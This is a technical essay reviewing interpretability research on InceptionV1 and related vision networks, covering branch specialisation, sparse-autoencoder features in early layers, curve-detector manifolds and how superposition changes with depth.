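The clusters are not fully independent of the human taxonomy, because Gorton named them by looking at a map of the features. The map was made with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder was also uneven. Gorton compared the autoencoder's features without trying any rotations, so two curves at different angles counted as different, while the crosscoder's measure treats them as nearly identical by design. The result shows that taking symmetry into account makes families easier to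 find, but it so far covers a single layer and leaves open how many of that layer's features belong to a family.

### Families that share a branch

The order of neurons in an undivided layer is arbitrary. In InceptionV1's branched layers, which start at mixed3a, each neuron belongs to one branch, and *Branch Specialization* reports that similar neurons tend to be in the same branch.

All nine detectors in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If the nine had landed at random, the probability of this would be

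(32 · 31 · … · 24) / (256 · 255 · … · 248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of 480 neurons. The probability of that is

(96 · 95 · … · 67) / (480 · 479 · … · 451) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

The conclusion would change little even if the researchers, who drew these families by hand, had made them fit the branches. If one of the nine black-and-white detectors had been in another branch, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would still be only about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the researchers had picked the most striking of a thousand combinations of family and branch, the chance of a result as striking as all nine in one branch would rise to a few in a million.

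A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the neurons as independent. Members of a family need nearly the same inputs, so a branch that suits one curve detector probably suits them all. In the extreme case, the whole family would always form in the same branch, and the chance that it formed in a branch with a fifth of the neurons would be about one in five. The tiny probabilities therefore rule out random placement of individual neurons, but they don't show how strongly a family tends to form in a particular branch, or why.

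**Filter size.** The branches also differ in filter size. Large filters help trace long curves, so curve detectors might gather in the 5×5 branch for that reason alone. *Branch Specialization* counters that mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features at the same scale, yet the 5×5 branch has no curves in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b. A 5×5 filter therefore doesn't determine what a branch detects, but filter size may still matter, since mixed3b's curves are larger and may benefit more from a large filter.

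AlexNet's designers split its first two layers in half so that the network would fit on two graphics processors. Both halves had filters of the same size, but one learned black-and-white Gabor filters and the other learned detectors for broad patches of colour. The same division appeared when researchers retrained AlexNet, split the first layers of other networks in two, or trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

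Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, also removed the difference in filter size. Their networks add up the outputs of several branches, vₖ(x), that have identical designs and differ only in their random initial weights. The gradient that trains branch k is the product of two parts:

(∂vₖ/∂θₖ)ᵀ · (dL/df)

Here θₖ is the branch's weights, f is the sum of all the branches, and L is the loss. The second part is the same for every branch and falls to zero once the sum is correct. So if one branch learns to handle some kind of image first, the others get little further pressure to learn to handle it.

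When 16 branches classified small photographs, some handled particular classes and others contributed almost nothing. One specialised in close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another in whole bodies. Branches can therefore specialise without differing in filter size. However, each of these branches was a complete small network that could solve part of the task. A branch of mixed3b supplies one set of features for the next layer to combine, so the explanation may not apply to it.

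*Branch Specialization* suggests a mechanism that fits InceptionV1 better. The first half of a branch learns features useful to the second half, and the second half tends to learn features it can build from the first half's output. In mixed3a, the first half of the 5×5 branch is a bottleneck of 16 channels. The 32 neurons after it must share those channels, which is much easier if they all use information about colour. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by widening the bottleneck and checking whether the black-and-white detectors spread to other branches.

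### The same organisation without branches

The split in AlexNet might have revealed a division that exists in undivided layers too, in which colour neurons mostly connect to colour neurons and Gabor filters to Gabor filters. To look for it, the researchers took the weights W between the first two layers of InceptionV1, neither of which has branches. They ignored the signs, because a strong inhibitory weight connects two neurons just as much as a strong excitatory one, and applied a singular value decomposition:

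|W| = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term describes one pattern in the connections, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The vector v₁ gives every neuron in the first layer a score, and u₁ does the same for the second layer. Neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same partners.

Suppose each of two layers has two colour neurons and two Gabor filters, and the weights between the layers have size 1 for neurons of the same kind and 0.2 for neurons of different kinds. Subtracting the average, 0.6, leaves 0.4 for the same kind and −0.4 for different kinds. A single term then describes the whole matrix, with a score of 1 for each colour neuron and −1 for each Gabor filter in both layers. The decomposition has separated colour neurons from Gabor filters using only the sizes of the weights.

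In InceptionV1, the first pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to follow frequency, or how fine a pattern each neuron detects. Training on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, gave a similar result. This led the researchers to predict that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. They then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch detected fine black-and-white patterns, one mostly black-and-white patterns of medium fineness, one medium colour patterns and one coarse colour patterns.

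That prediction is the best evidence that branches reveal an organisation that exists even without them. The decomposition alone is weaker evidence. The researchers put question marks after their labels, "color?" and "frequency?", and did not report how much of the weight matrix the two patterns explain. Unless one subtracts an average first, as in the example, the leading pattern also reflects each neuron's overall connection strength, so colour neurons might differ from the others on it partly because their weights are larger.

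Olah later called this small experiment more satisfying than the main result about branches, because it doesn't depend on the architecture and arranges neurons along several axes instead of dividing them into a few groups. He expected the same organisation in other layers wherever related features connect to each other more than to unrelated ones.

In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 and several other networks. The stripes mean that the filters distinguish high from low but not left from right. Most of these networks then average each channel over the whole image, which discards position, and the researchers suspect that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position. Training on images turned on their side made the stripes vertical. Removing the averaging step eliminated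 the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. Because banding occurs in a late layer, it reveals little about early vision, but it shows that a layer's organisation can depend on both the architecture and the training images.

### Features that cross branches

The counts for mixed3a and mixed3b are of neurons. They don't show whether each feature stays within one branch, because a feature's direction can involve neurons in several. Gorton at first assumed that features would stay within one branch, reasoning that a network would represent each feature in the branch with the most suitable filter size. To save computation, the original autoencoders therefore covered only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

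Results from a later autoencoder, trained on all of mixed3b, contradicted this assumption. Gorton measured how much of each feature's direction lay in the 5×5 branch, counting only positive weights. The most specialised feature had about 80% of its direction in that branch, and some had almost none. Many features seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which agrees with the earlier neuron count.

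The 5×5 branch has 20% of the layer's neurons, so a feature spread evenly across the layer would score 20% if the percentage is a share of the direction's squared length, or 45% (the square root of 0.2) if it is a ratio of lengths. A score of 80% is well above both baselines and a score near zero is well below them, so features are clearly not distributed at random. But even the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch lie partly outside it.

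Gorton attributes the spread to superposition across branches. That may be right, but an autoencoder's direction also includes neurons that tend to fire at the same time. A boundary detector in the 3×3 branch will often fire on curves, so it could appear in a curve feature's direction even if features don't share neurons. Either way, the 30 curve-related neurons now look like an extreme case, since most of the layer's features don't belong so clearly to one branch.

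Olah wrote in 2023 that branch specialisation breaks down later in the network, probably because of superposition. If so, it should reappear among the features that sparse autoencoders find. Gorton's preliminary results are mixed. Mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b. In mixed5b, near the end of the network, a small fraction of features were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but most were more spread out.

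Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest feature strengths for each input, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Bozoukov trained one on each layer, with k set to 32, a dictionary 16 times as large as the layer and about a billion activation vectors, and looked at which features were concentrated in which branch.

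The 5×5 branch of mixed4a seemed to specialise in complex geometric shapes, as the Circuits researchers had suspected. In mixed4b it tended to represent animals in particular positions and poses, in mixed4c a mixture of poses and general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e particular species. Colour features in mixed4d tended to be in the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed an animal feature in mixed4c, which in turn feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. All of these features were mainly in the 5×5 branches.

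This evidence is much weaker than the counts for early vision. The paper shows selected examples, not a full list of features, so readers can't tell from it what share of a layer's animal features are in the 5×5 branch. ImageNet has many animal classes, so we would expect animal features in every branch of these layers. Finding them in the 5×5 branch is notable only if they are rarer in the other branches.

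These percentages could again refer to length or squared length, and here the difference matters more. Bozoukov treats the animal feature in mixed4c as specialised because about 40% of its norm is in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. An evenly spread feature would score 12.5% by squared length but 35% by length, so the animal feature is either three times as concentrated in the branch as an evenly spread one or hardly more concentrated at all. In mixed4d, animal-part features scored between 40% and 60%, which is above both baselines but still leaves about half of each feature outside the branch.

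The claim that colour features are concentrated in the 1×1 branch of mixed4d is easier to believe, because a filter that covers one position is enough to compare colours. But that explains the pattern by filter size, which the AlexNet result was supposed to rule out. To separate the effect of filter size from that of branching, someone would have to label a random sample of features without knowing their branches, then do the same in a network whose branches all have the same filters.

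## Features that sparse autoencoders found hidden in early layers

Gorton's sparse autoencoders found curve detectors in early vision at orientations that the known neurons don't cover. These might be extra features that the network has packed into too few neurons, in which case early vision would have real superposition, just less than other layers. But orientation is continuous, so the new detectors might just be more samples of a quantity that the neurons already represent.

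### Five autoencoders

Gorton made each dictionary between two and eight times as large as the set of neurons it described.

| Layer | Neurons covered | Directions in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | All 64 | 128 (2×) |
| conv2d1 | All 64 | 256 (4×) |
| conv2d2 | All 192 | 768 (4×) |
| mixed3a | 128, in the 3×3 branch | 1,024 (8×) |
| mixed3b | 96, in the 5×5 branch | 768 (8×) |

Gorton took activations at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, or about ten million activations, and trained the sparse autoencoders on them for about 500 passes, a total of 5 billion.

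Most positions in a photograph produce small activations, often because they show plain background. To save computation, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activation, so the autoencoders learned mainly from strong responses. They may describe weak responses less well, which make up most of a curve detector's firing.

Gorton also multiplied each strength by the length of its direction before adding it to the penalty. This serves the same purpose as the usual method, which fixes the length of every direction.

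Gorton also checked the PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 against the original and found small errors in a normalisation step that significantly changed the network's behaviour. Fixing them made the new features comparable with the neurons the Circuits researchers described in 2020.

### What they found

Gorton repeated the Circuits researchers' experiment with drawn curves. Some features in mixed3b closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that fell in gaps between the neurons' tuning curves.

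The autoencoders also split some hard-to-label neurons into separate features. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, the mixed neuron that the Circuits researchers could not classify, split into features for its different patterns, including brightness gradients at various angles. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, a boundary detector that responds more strongly when there is fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

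Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation fell for the double curve and rose for the two single curves.

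One would expect this trend from a mistake. Suppose a left curve adds equal amounts to neuron 359 and one other neuron. An autoencoder with a direction for this combination can describe the curve with a single strength of 1. Using the two neurons' own axes instead takes two strengths of 0.71, or 1.41 in total. With a low penalty, the extra direction may still help because it improves the reconstruction slightly, but a higher penalty outweighs that improvement. The general weakening caused by a higher penalty can't explain the trend alone, because the single curves grew stronger. Still, the evidence comes from only three autoencoders and uses maximum activations, which depend on a few extreme images.

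### How far the examples go

Gorton calls the work a very early report and says the examples seem representative, but does not try to establish this systematically. The paper illustrates one feature from each layer, plus the curves and the split neurons. It does not report what share of the features made sense, how many lacked a matching neuron, or how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed each layer, so we cannot determine from it how much superposition early vision contains.

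The five autoencoders also covered only 544 of early vision's 1,056 neurons. The one for mixed3a left out the 5×5 branch, which contains all nine of the layer's detectors for black and white versus colour. Features that span multiple branches, which Gorton later found to be common in mixed3b, could appear only in part.

A further doubt about the very first layers is that any clean edges an autoencoder finds in conv2d0 may reflect the statistics of ImageNet more than how InceptionV1 represents it. *Structuring Sparsity* notes that Olshausen and Field trained a sparse coding algorithm on nothing but natural images in 1996, and it learned small oriented edge patterns like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly. A sparse dictionary of edges can therefore come from photographs alone. Training the same autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights would be a useful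 control. The doubt is weaker for mixed3b, where a feature such as a fur boundary is much harder to get directly from pixels.

Even the splitting of neuron 44 is not quite evidence of superposition, because feature directions rotated relative to the neurons would also make it polysemantic. Conv2d1 has 64 dimensions, so superposition requires more than 64 features, and a dictionary of 256 directions does not establish that the layer has more than 64.

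### One more feature or one more angle

The missing curve detectors look like better evidence because they extend a family that already has neurons, but they may only be blends of those neurons. Suppose two neighbouring curve neurons prefer orientations of 0 and 36 degrees, and a photograph contains a curve at 18 degrees. Both neurons fire at perhaps two-thirds of their maximum, so the activation vector points halfway between their axes. An autoencoder can learn that direction, and in tests that direction will behave like a detector for curves at 18 degrees. It would correctly describe how the layer responds to such curves, but it would add nothing to what the two neurons already represent.

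The tuning plots can make such a feature look more distinct than it is. Gorton measured each neuron's or feature's response in standard deviations of its own activation. A feature that rarely activates has a small standard deviation, so a modest joint response from two neurons can appear as a very large response from one feature.

Counting directions as features also almost guarantees a finding of superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents only the angle of a line and how strongly the line is present. If an autoencoder describes this layer with 24 directions, their matrix of dot products, WᵀW, is not invertible. The layer therefore meets the test for superposition that Elhage and colleagues proposed, even though it has two dimensions for the two numbers it represents.

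Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a definition that avoids this. They treat an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds. If manifold i lies in a subspace of kᵢ dimensions and the layer has d dimensions, there is superposition when

Σᵢ kᵢ > d

An ordinary feature has a kᵢ of 1. The imaginary line detector has a kᵢ of 2 however many directions an autoencoder uses for it, so its layer has no superposition. Under this definition, the two explanations of Gorton's results are also compatible, because curves could form one manifold in a layer crowded with other manifolds.

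### Tiling a circle

An autoencoder divides a manifold into small pieces because its penalty rewards it for doing so. Take activations that lie on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and a dictionary of n directions spaced evenly around it. An activation that points exactly along one of the directions has a total strength of 1. One that falls between two neighbours needs some of each. If Δ is the angle between neighbours and φ is the activation's angle from the nearer one, the total is

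cos(Δ/2 − φ) / cos(Δ/2)

This is largest halfway between them. Averaged over the whole circle, it comes to tan(π/n) / (π/n).

| Directions | Angle between neighbours | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 1.654 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

Every row reconstructs the circle perfectly, so the rows differ only in the penalty. A larger dictionary can always reduce the penalty by dividing the circle more finely, even though the number of quantities in the data stays the same. The gains soon become tiny, because the penalty's excess over 1 falls roughly as 1/n², so doubling the number of directions removes about three-quarters of it.

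In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on such a circle. As the number of directions rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each direction covered a smaller arc, and the loss fell slightly at each step. The loss could keep improving until dozens of directions covered the circle.

A larger dictionary will not necessarily produce more curve detectors. Michaud and colleagues found that when activations varied in length between 0.5 and 2, extra directions stopped helping the autoencoders after about two for each dimension of the manifold's subspace, or about four in a plane.

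The reason probably lies in the encoder. To cover a narrow arc, a feature has to stay silent until its weighted sum exceeds some threshold c. For an activation of length r at an angle φ from the feature's preferred direction, this means

r cos φ > c

With the threshold c at 0.9, an activation of length 1 triggers the feature within 26 degrees on either side of its direction. At length 2 the range widens to 63 degrees, and at length 0.5 the feature never fires. Only a threshold of zero gives the same arc at every length, but that arc is half the circle, and the best an autoencoder can do is use a positive and a negative direction for each axis.

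Michaud and colleagues regard varying lengths as the more realistic case. Early vision surely fits it, since the curve neuron 3b:379 fires anywhere from faintly to very strongly. This makes it less likely that Gorton's extra detectors are the start of an endless series, though there could still be a few extra detectors because the curve family occupies more than two dimensions.

They also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 directions on all of mixed3b, 16 for every neuron. A meaningful fraction of the directions had a neighbour pointing almost the same way. Tiling would produce this, since neighbouring directions spaced evenly around a flat circle have a cosine similarity of 0.81 if there are ten of them and 0.97 if there are 24. But the near-parallel directions might also be duplicates. Two identical directions at half strength get the same penalty as one at full strength, so training does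 little to remove copies. Checking which curves they respond to would distinguish the two cases, since duplicates fire for the same curves and tiles fire for slightly different ones.

**Rare features.** Tiling could also hide features, because every direction spent on a common manifold is unavailable for something else. Michaud and colleagues model this as a budget. If feature i is active with probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ directions, training minimises

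Σᵢ pᵢ L(nᵢ)

where L is the loss that remains on a feature with that many directions. An ordinary feature needs one direction and gains nothing from a second. A manifold may keep gaining, and if it is common enough, a small gain on it can outweigh discovering a rare feature. In one simulation with a single manifold, the most frequent feature of all, a dictionary of 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

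Orientation alone would not take up so many directions, because adding more on a circle soon brings little improvement. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, with all points at the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 directions. Real curves vary in radius, thickness and contrast as well as orientation, so their manifold could have more dimensions than a circle. Michaud and colleagues could not say whether autoencoders waste directions this way in practice. The size of a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features in early vision, and it could be too high or too low.

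### One block for all the curves

A list of directions leaves out how they are arranged. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this arrangement also needs explaining. It clearly matters for curves, since detectors for similar angles overlap and a list that treated them as unrelated would hide this. In the simplest account of superposition, however, the exact placement of features hardly matters as long as their interference stays low.

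*Structuring Sparsity*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore replaces single directions with blocks. In the version its researchers used on InceptionV1, each block g is a set of perpendicular directions D_g, and the reconstruction is

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

where z_g is a list of coordinates within the block. For each input, the method keeps the few blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length and sets the others to zero. The length of z_g indicates how strongly a pattern is present, and its direction indicates which version of the pattern it is. Sparsity applies to the number of active blocks, so there is no reward for slicing a manifold into arcs.

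On artificial data made by adding points from known manifolds, block methods recovered an average of 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. On InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed them as a single connected loop. The researchers conclude that the autoencoder, not the network, produces the separate curve features.

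They then rotated a drawn curve through a full turn and broke the block's response, m(θ), into harmonics:

m(θ) = Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

Leaving aside a constant, the first harmonic, which repeats every full turn, held 59% of the variance. The second, which repeats every half turn, held 18%, and the third, which repeats every third of a turn, held 12%. To check that the higher harmonics were not noise, the researchers replaced everything but the first harmonic with random noise of equal energy. The second and third then fell to 0.04% each, so the original ones come from the network.

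Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe these harmonics as a newly documented property of the network. They say the second harmonic explains why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. But any neuron that responds equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down has only even harmonics by definition, so saying that it reads the second harmonic comes close to restating that it repeats every 180 degrees.

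A larger problem is that a set of entirely separate detectors would also produce these harmonics. Suppose each curve neuron has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of σ radians. The share of variance in harmonic ω is then proportional to

exp(−σ²ω²)

For a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the shares are very close to those the researchers measured in the network's raw response, before the block reconstructed it.

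| Share of variance in harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 44% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| Block's reconstruction | 59% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| Bell-shaped detectors, σ = 20° | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The calculation has one adjustable number, the width. It doesn't assume a continuous representation or any particular spacing of the neurons' preferred angles. The noise test can't rule out separate detectors as the explanation, because they aren't noise.

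The single block is ambiguous for a similar reason. Its sixteen dimensions could hold the axes of all ten plain curve neurons in mixed3b, and the block would then stay active at every orientation even if the ten neurons were separate features. The tests on artificial data show that block methods can recover manifolds that exist. For InceptionV1, it would also help to know how readily these methods merge features that don't belong together.

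The harmonics help estimate how many curve directions an autoencoder should find. Each harmonic takes up a plane, so the first three need six dimensions and the first four need eight. If the limit of two directions per dimension applied here, it would give 12 to 16 curve features, a few more than the ten neurons. That would be consistent with the autoencoder filling in some missing members of the curve family. This estimate is loose because Michaud and colleagues tested spheres and say they are unsure what happens on manifolds that ripple through extra dimensions, as this one does.

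### Measurements that could settle it

In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah suggested continuity as one sign that a set of directions is really a multidimensional feature. For example, if a language model represents midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days are probably not separate features. Curves pass this test too easily, because a small rotation of a drawn curve changes the pixels only slightly, so the response of almost any detector will change smoothly too.

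Olah also asks whether some set of one-dimensional features is a particularly natural way to describe the manifold. In early vision, the ten curve neurons are an obvious candidate, because the layer's privileged basis gives them a status that other directions in their subspace lack. One could accept that orientation is a manifold and still regard the neurons as the best coordinates for it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, compare curve detectors to a family of features they found in a language model, and treat the discrete and continuous descriptions of that family as two views of one object. If both views are legitimate, the useful question is whether the missing detectors add anything to the layer beyond what the known neurons contain.

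Bhalla and colleagues group autoencoder features by how often they fire together, after allowing for how often each fires overall. Features that share a manifold either fire together or strongly exclude each other. This method worked better than comparing the features' directions, and it could probably group the curve family back together. But separate detectors for different angles would also exclude each other, because two curves seldom occupy the same position in a photograph.

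One test that takes little compute is to retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights and with dictionaries of different sizes. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a manifold allows many equally good tilings, so different runs can find different ones. If the missing detectors are real features, they should keep returning at the same angles, but if they are samples from a manifold, their angles should shift and their number should change with the settings. Stable angles would be weaker evidence for real features than unstable angles would be for samples, since gaps between the ten neurons might cause every run to place new directions at the same angles.

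One could also compare a pair of curves at 0 and 36 degrees with a single curve at 18 degrees. If the responses to the pair simply added up, neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves 20 degrees wide would give activation vectors that point in almost the same direction for both drawings, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. A detector for 18 degrees that only combines its neighbours should therefore fire for both, whereas one that has its own source of information in the layers below should prefer the single curve.

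**Removing the overlap.** The most direct test would split a missing detector's direction into two parts, one made from the known curve neurons and a remainder:

d = d_known + d_rest

If d_rest is close to zero, the feature is a sample of what those neurons represent. A large d_rest isn't enough to show that the feature is separate, because autoencoder directions can include neurons that merely tend to fire at the same time. The next step would be to add d_rest to the network's activations and check whether later layers respond as they do to a curve at the missing angle.

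Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes interventions on a manifold in a much simpler vision model, which predicts the next frame of a simulation of a car rolling around a valley. The model's activations for different car positions lie along a curve. Moving an activation along that curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted frame, while moving it in a straight line between two positions often garbled the frame. This is stronger evidence for a manifold than a smooth plot, because it tests how the model uses the representation.

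None of these tests would measure how much superposition the whole layer has. Under the definition of Bhalla and colleagues, that would require finding the subspace of every family in the layer, adding up the dimensions and comparing the total with the number of neurons. The total would depend on how much of the variance each family's subspace had to cover. For curves, six dimensions cover 89% of the variance in the block's response and eight cover 96%. But if the total for mixed3b were well over its 480 neurons under any reasonable cutoff, the layer would have superposition whatever shape its features took. Neither Gorton nor the Goodfire researchers give such a total.

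The number of features matters most for neurons like conv2d1's neuron 44, which combines brightness gradients with colour contrast. A manifold can explain why new curve detectors appear between old ones, and perhaps why neuron 359 responds to two angles, since both angles could be values of a single quantity. It explains neuron 44 poorly, because turning or stretching one of its patterns does not produce the other. Neuron 44 therefore mixes features whether or not other features in the layer form manifolds. A change of axes could separate the layer's features completely if they fit into 64 dimensions. Otherwise, some interference will remain in any set of axes.

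## How superposition changes in deeper layers

The name "superposition" comes from a case that begins in mixed4c, three layers past the end of early vision. That layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer, mixed4d, spreads the car signal over neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called the resulting polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate", because the network already had a neuron that detected only cars.

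Suppose four neurons in mixed4d each detect a different dog feature, and a car at strength 1 adds ½ to all four. A neuron in the next layer could recover the car by giving each of them a weight of ½. It would receive a total of 1 from a car but only ½ from any single dog feature, so with a bias of −½ it would fire for the car and not for the dog feature. If a dog shows two of the four features at once, the total is 1, the same as for a car. The method therefore works best with dog features that seldom appear together, such as the faces of four different breeds.

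Neuron 55 in mixed4e, one layer further on, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Finding both cat faces and cat legs in one neuron is a little surprising if the network packs features together because they seldom co-occur. But a cat's face and legs rarely occupy the same position in an image, and a later neuron that detects cats could use either.

A neuron can respond to several kinds of image without being polysemantic. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dog heads whether they face left or right. Olah and colleagues call such neurons multifaceted, because the images look different but all show a dog's head. Deeper layers often combine cases like this, so a program that only checks whether the images that activate a neuron most look alike may misclassify a dog-head detector as polysemantic.

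The car and cat neurons are individual examples, so they don't show how common such mixing is. Olah's 2020 estimate gives a rough idea, since it implies that his team understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the later layers. Some of the difference from early vision must be because the team had studied early vision for much longer.

### Why object features should share more

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds, so a feature found only on one breed's face is present in perhaps one photograph in a thousand. If it fills a tenth of the positions in that photograph, it is active at one position in 10,000 overall, whereas the curve detector 3b:379 fires at one in nine. In the earlier example of two features and one dimension, sharing the dimension at the curve detector's frequency was worthwhile only if the second feature had at least about 6% of the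 first one's importance. At a frequency of one position in 10,000, the second feature needs only a twenty-thousandth of the first one's importance.

Rarity also removes an obstacle that early layers face, which is that the width needed to guarantee an accurate linear reading grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once. Suppose a later layer represents 5,000 features, each active at one position in a thousand. About five are active at once, and five squared is 25, far below the 512 neurons of mixed4c. A later layer can therefore represent many more features than an early layer and still be easier to read, if each feature is rare enough.

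The number of useful features probably rises with depth too, because a window that covers most of an animal can contain far more distinguishable things than one that covers a few pixels. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) varied the number of features and their rarity separately in toy networks with 20 hidden dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. The more features there were per dimension, the less sparse they had to be before superposition dominated. The greater number and rarity of features in deeper layers should therefore both make superposition more likely.

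In the first run of the same experiments, some features appeared to be in superposition only because the networks had not trained for long enough. The networks had 20 dimensions for 20 features, so no feature needed to share a dimension. About 8% of features still appeared to be in superposition when each was absent 95% of the time, and about 82% when each was absent 99% of the time. Features specific to one breed also get few training examples, so some of the mixing in InceptionV1's later layers could result from too little training.

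### Matching two copies of a network

Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained image classifier, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of superposition. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) compares two copies of the same network trained from different random weights. If both copies learn the same features but pack them into neurons differently, their neurons will match poorly. Separating the features with sparse autoencoders should then improve the match.

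They measured the match with a method called soft matching:

score = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the responses to the same images of neuron i in one copy and neuron j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to that pair. Within a layer, every neuron's weights add up to the same total. When the two layers have the same number of neurons, the best solution pairs each neuron with one neuron in the other layer, and the score is the average correlation of the pairs.

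To see why superposition lowers this score, take independent features with equal variance. One copy has a neuron that represents x₁ alone, and the best partner in the other copy mixes three features equally:

b = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / √3

Dividing by √3 gives b the same variance as x₁. The correlation between the two neurons is then 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both copies represent x₁. With n features mixed equally, the correlation is 1/√n.

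The score can fall further if both copies mix features. Suppose one copy groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Each neuron shares only one of its two features with its best match in the other copy, so the correlation is ½. More generally, if two neurons each mix n features equally and share k of them, their correlation is k/n.

Longon and colleagues prove that the score returns to 1 if both copies represent the same features, those features are sparse enough, the mixtures are well behaved, and a method recovers the features exactly. Real autoencoders don't recover features exactly, so the researchers first tested them on toy networks that compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons.

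The two copies of each toy network arranged their shared features differently. When neurons were compared by their weights for those features, almost every one had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other copy. Comparing autoencoder features instead raised the match considerably for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and brought it close to 1 at 32. It lowered the match for networks with 8 neurons, and the researchers suspect this was because the two copies had learned few of the same features. Those networks had the fewest neurons and therefore the most pressure to use superposition, so a lower match after using autoencoders does not show that a layer has little superposition.

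The researchers then compared pairs of two larger kinds of network, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, which they had trained on ImageNet. ResNet50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches of 16×16 pixels and passes information between them. The researchers tested an intermediate and a deep layer of each, using 50,000 photographs that the networks had not trained on.

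| Layer | Neurons | Match after switching to autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, intermediate | 128 | Lower |
| ResNet50, deep | 512 | Higher |
| ViT-B/16, intermediate | 768 | Higher |
| ViT-B/16, deep | 768 | Higher, with a larger gain |

Longon and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper layers have more superposition. They suggest that the intermediate layer of ResNet50 may contain simple features that are already well separated, so the harm from the autoencoders' errors outweighs the benefit of separating features further. Their interpretation agrees with the expected trend, but each result depends on the balance between these two effects, and the experiment doesn't measure them separately.

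Feature manifolds could also explain the drop in ResNet50. Two autoencoders can divide the same range of curve angles at different points, and their features will then match imperfectly even if the two networks represent curves identically. Intermediate layers probably contain many features that vary continuously in orientation. If the neurons there already have consistent preferred angles, replacing them with autoencoder features that divide the range arbitrarily would lower the match whether or not the layer has superposition.

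The vision transformer raises a different problem because it was tested on the outputs of its MLP blocks, which the network adds to a running total without first applying an activation function to each number. These outputs therefore have no strongly privileged basis. Two copies of the network could represent the same 768 features in 768 perpendicular directions, with no superposition, and still match poorly because one copy's directions are rotated relative to the other's. An autoencoder that found the feature directions would improve the match by undoing the rotation. This might be why autoencoders helped at both depths in the transformer but only at the deeper one in ResNet50, where a ReLU follows the layer. Rotation alone would not explain why the gain grew with depth.

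Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check how the real networks arrange their features, and that the autoencoders might be constructing new representations instead of separating existing ones. Two layers per network are also too few to show the shape of any trend with depth. The shallower ResNet50 layer is about two-fifths of the way through the network, so the experiment doesn't directly test the layers that correspond to early vision.

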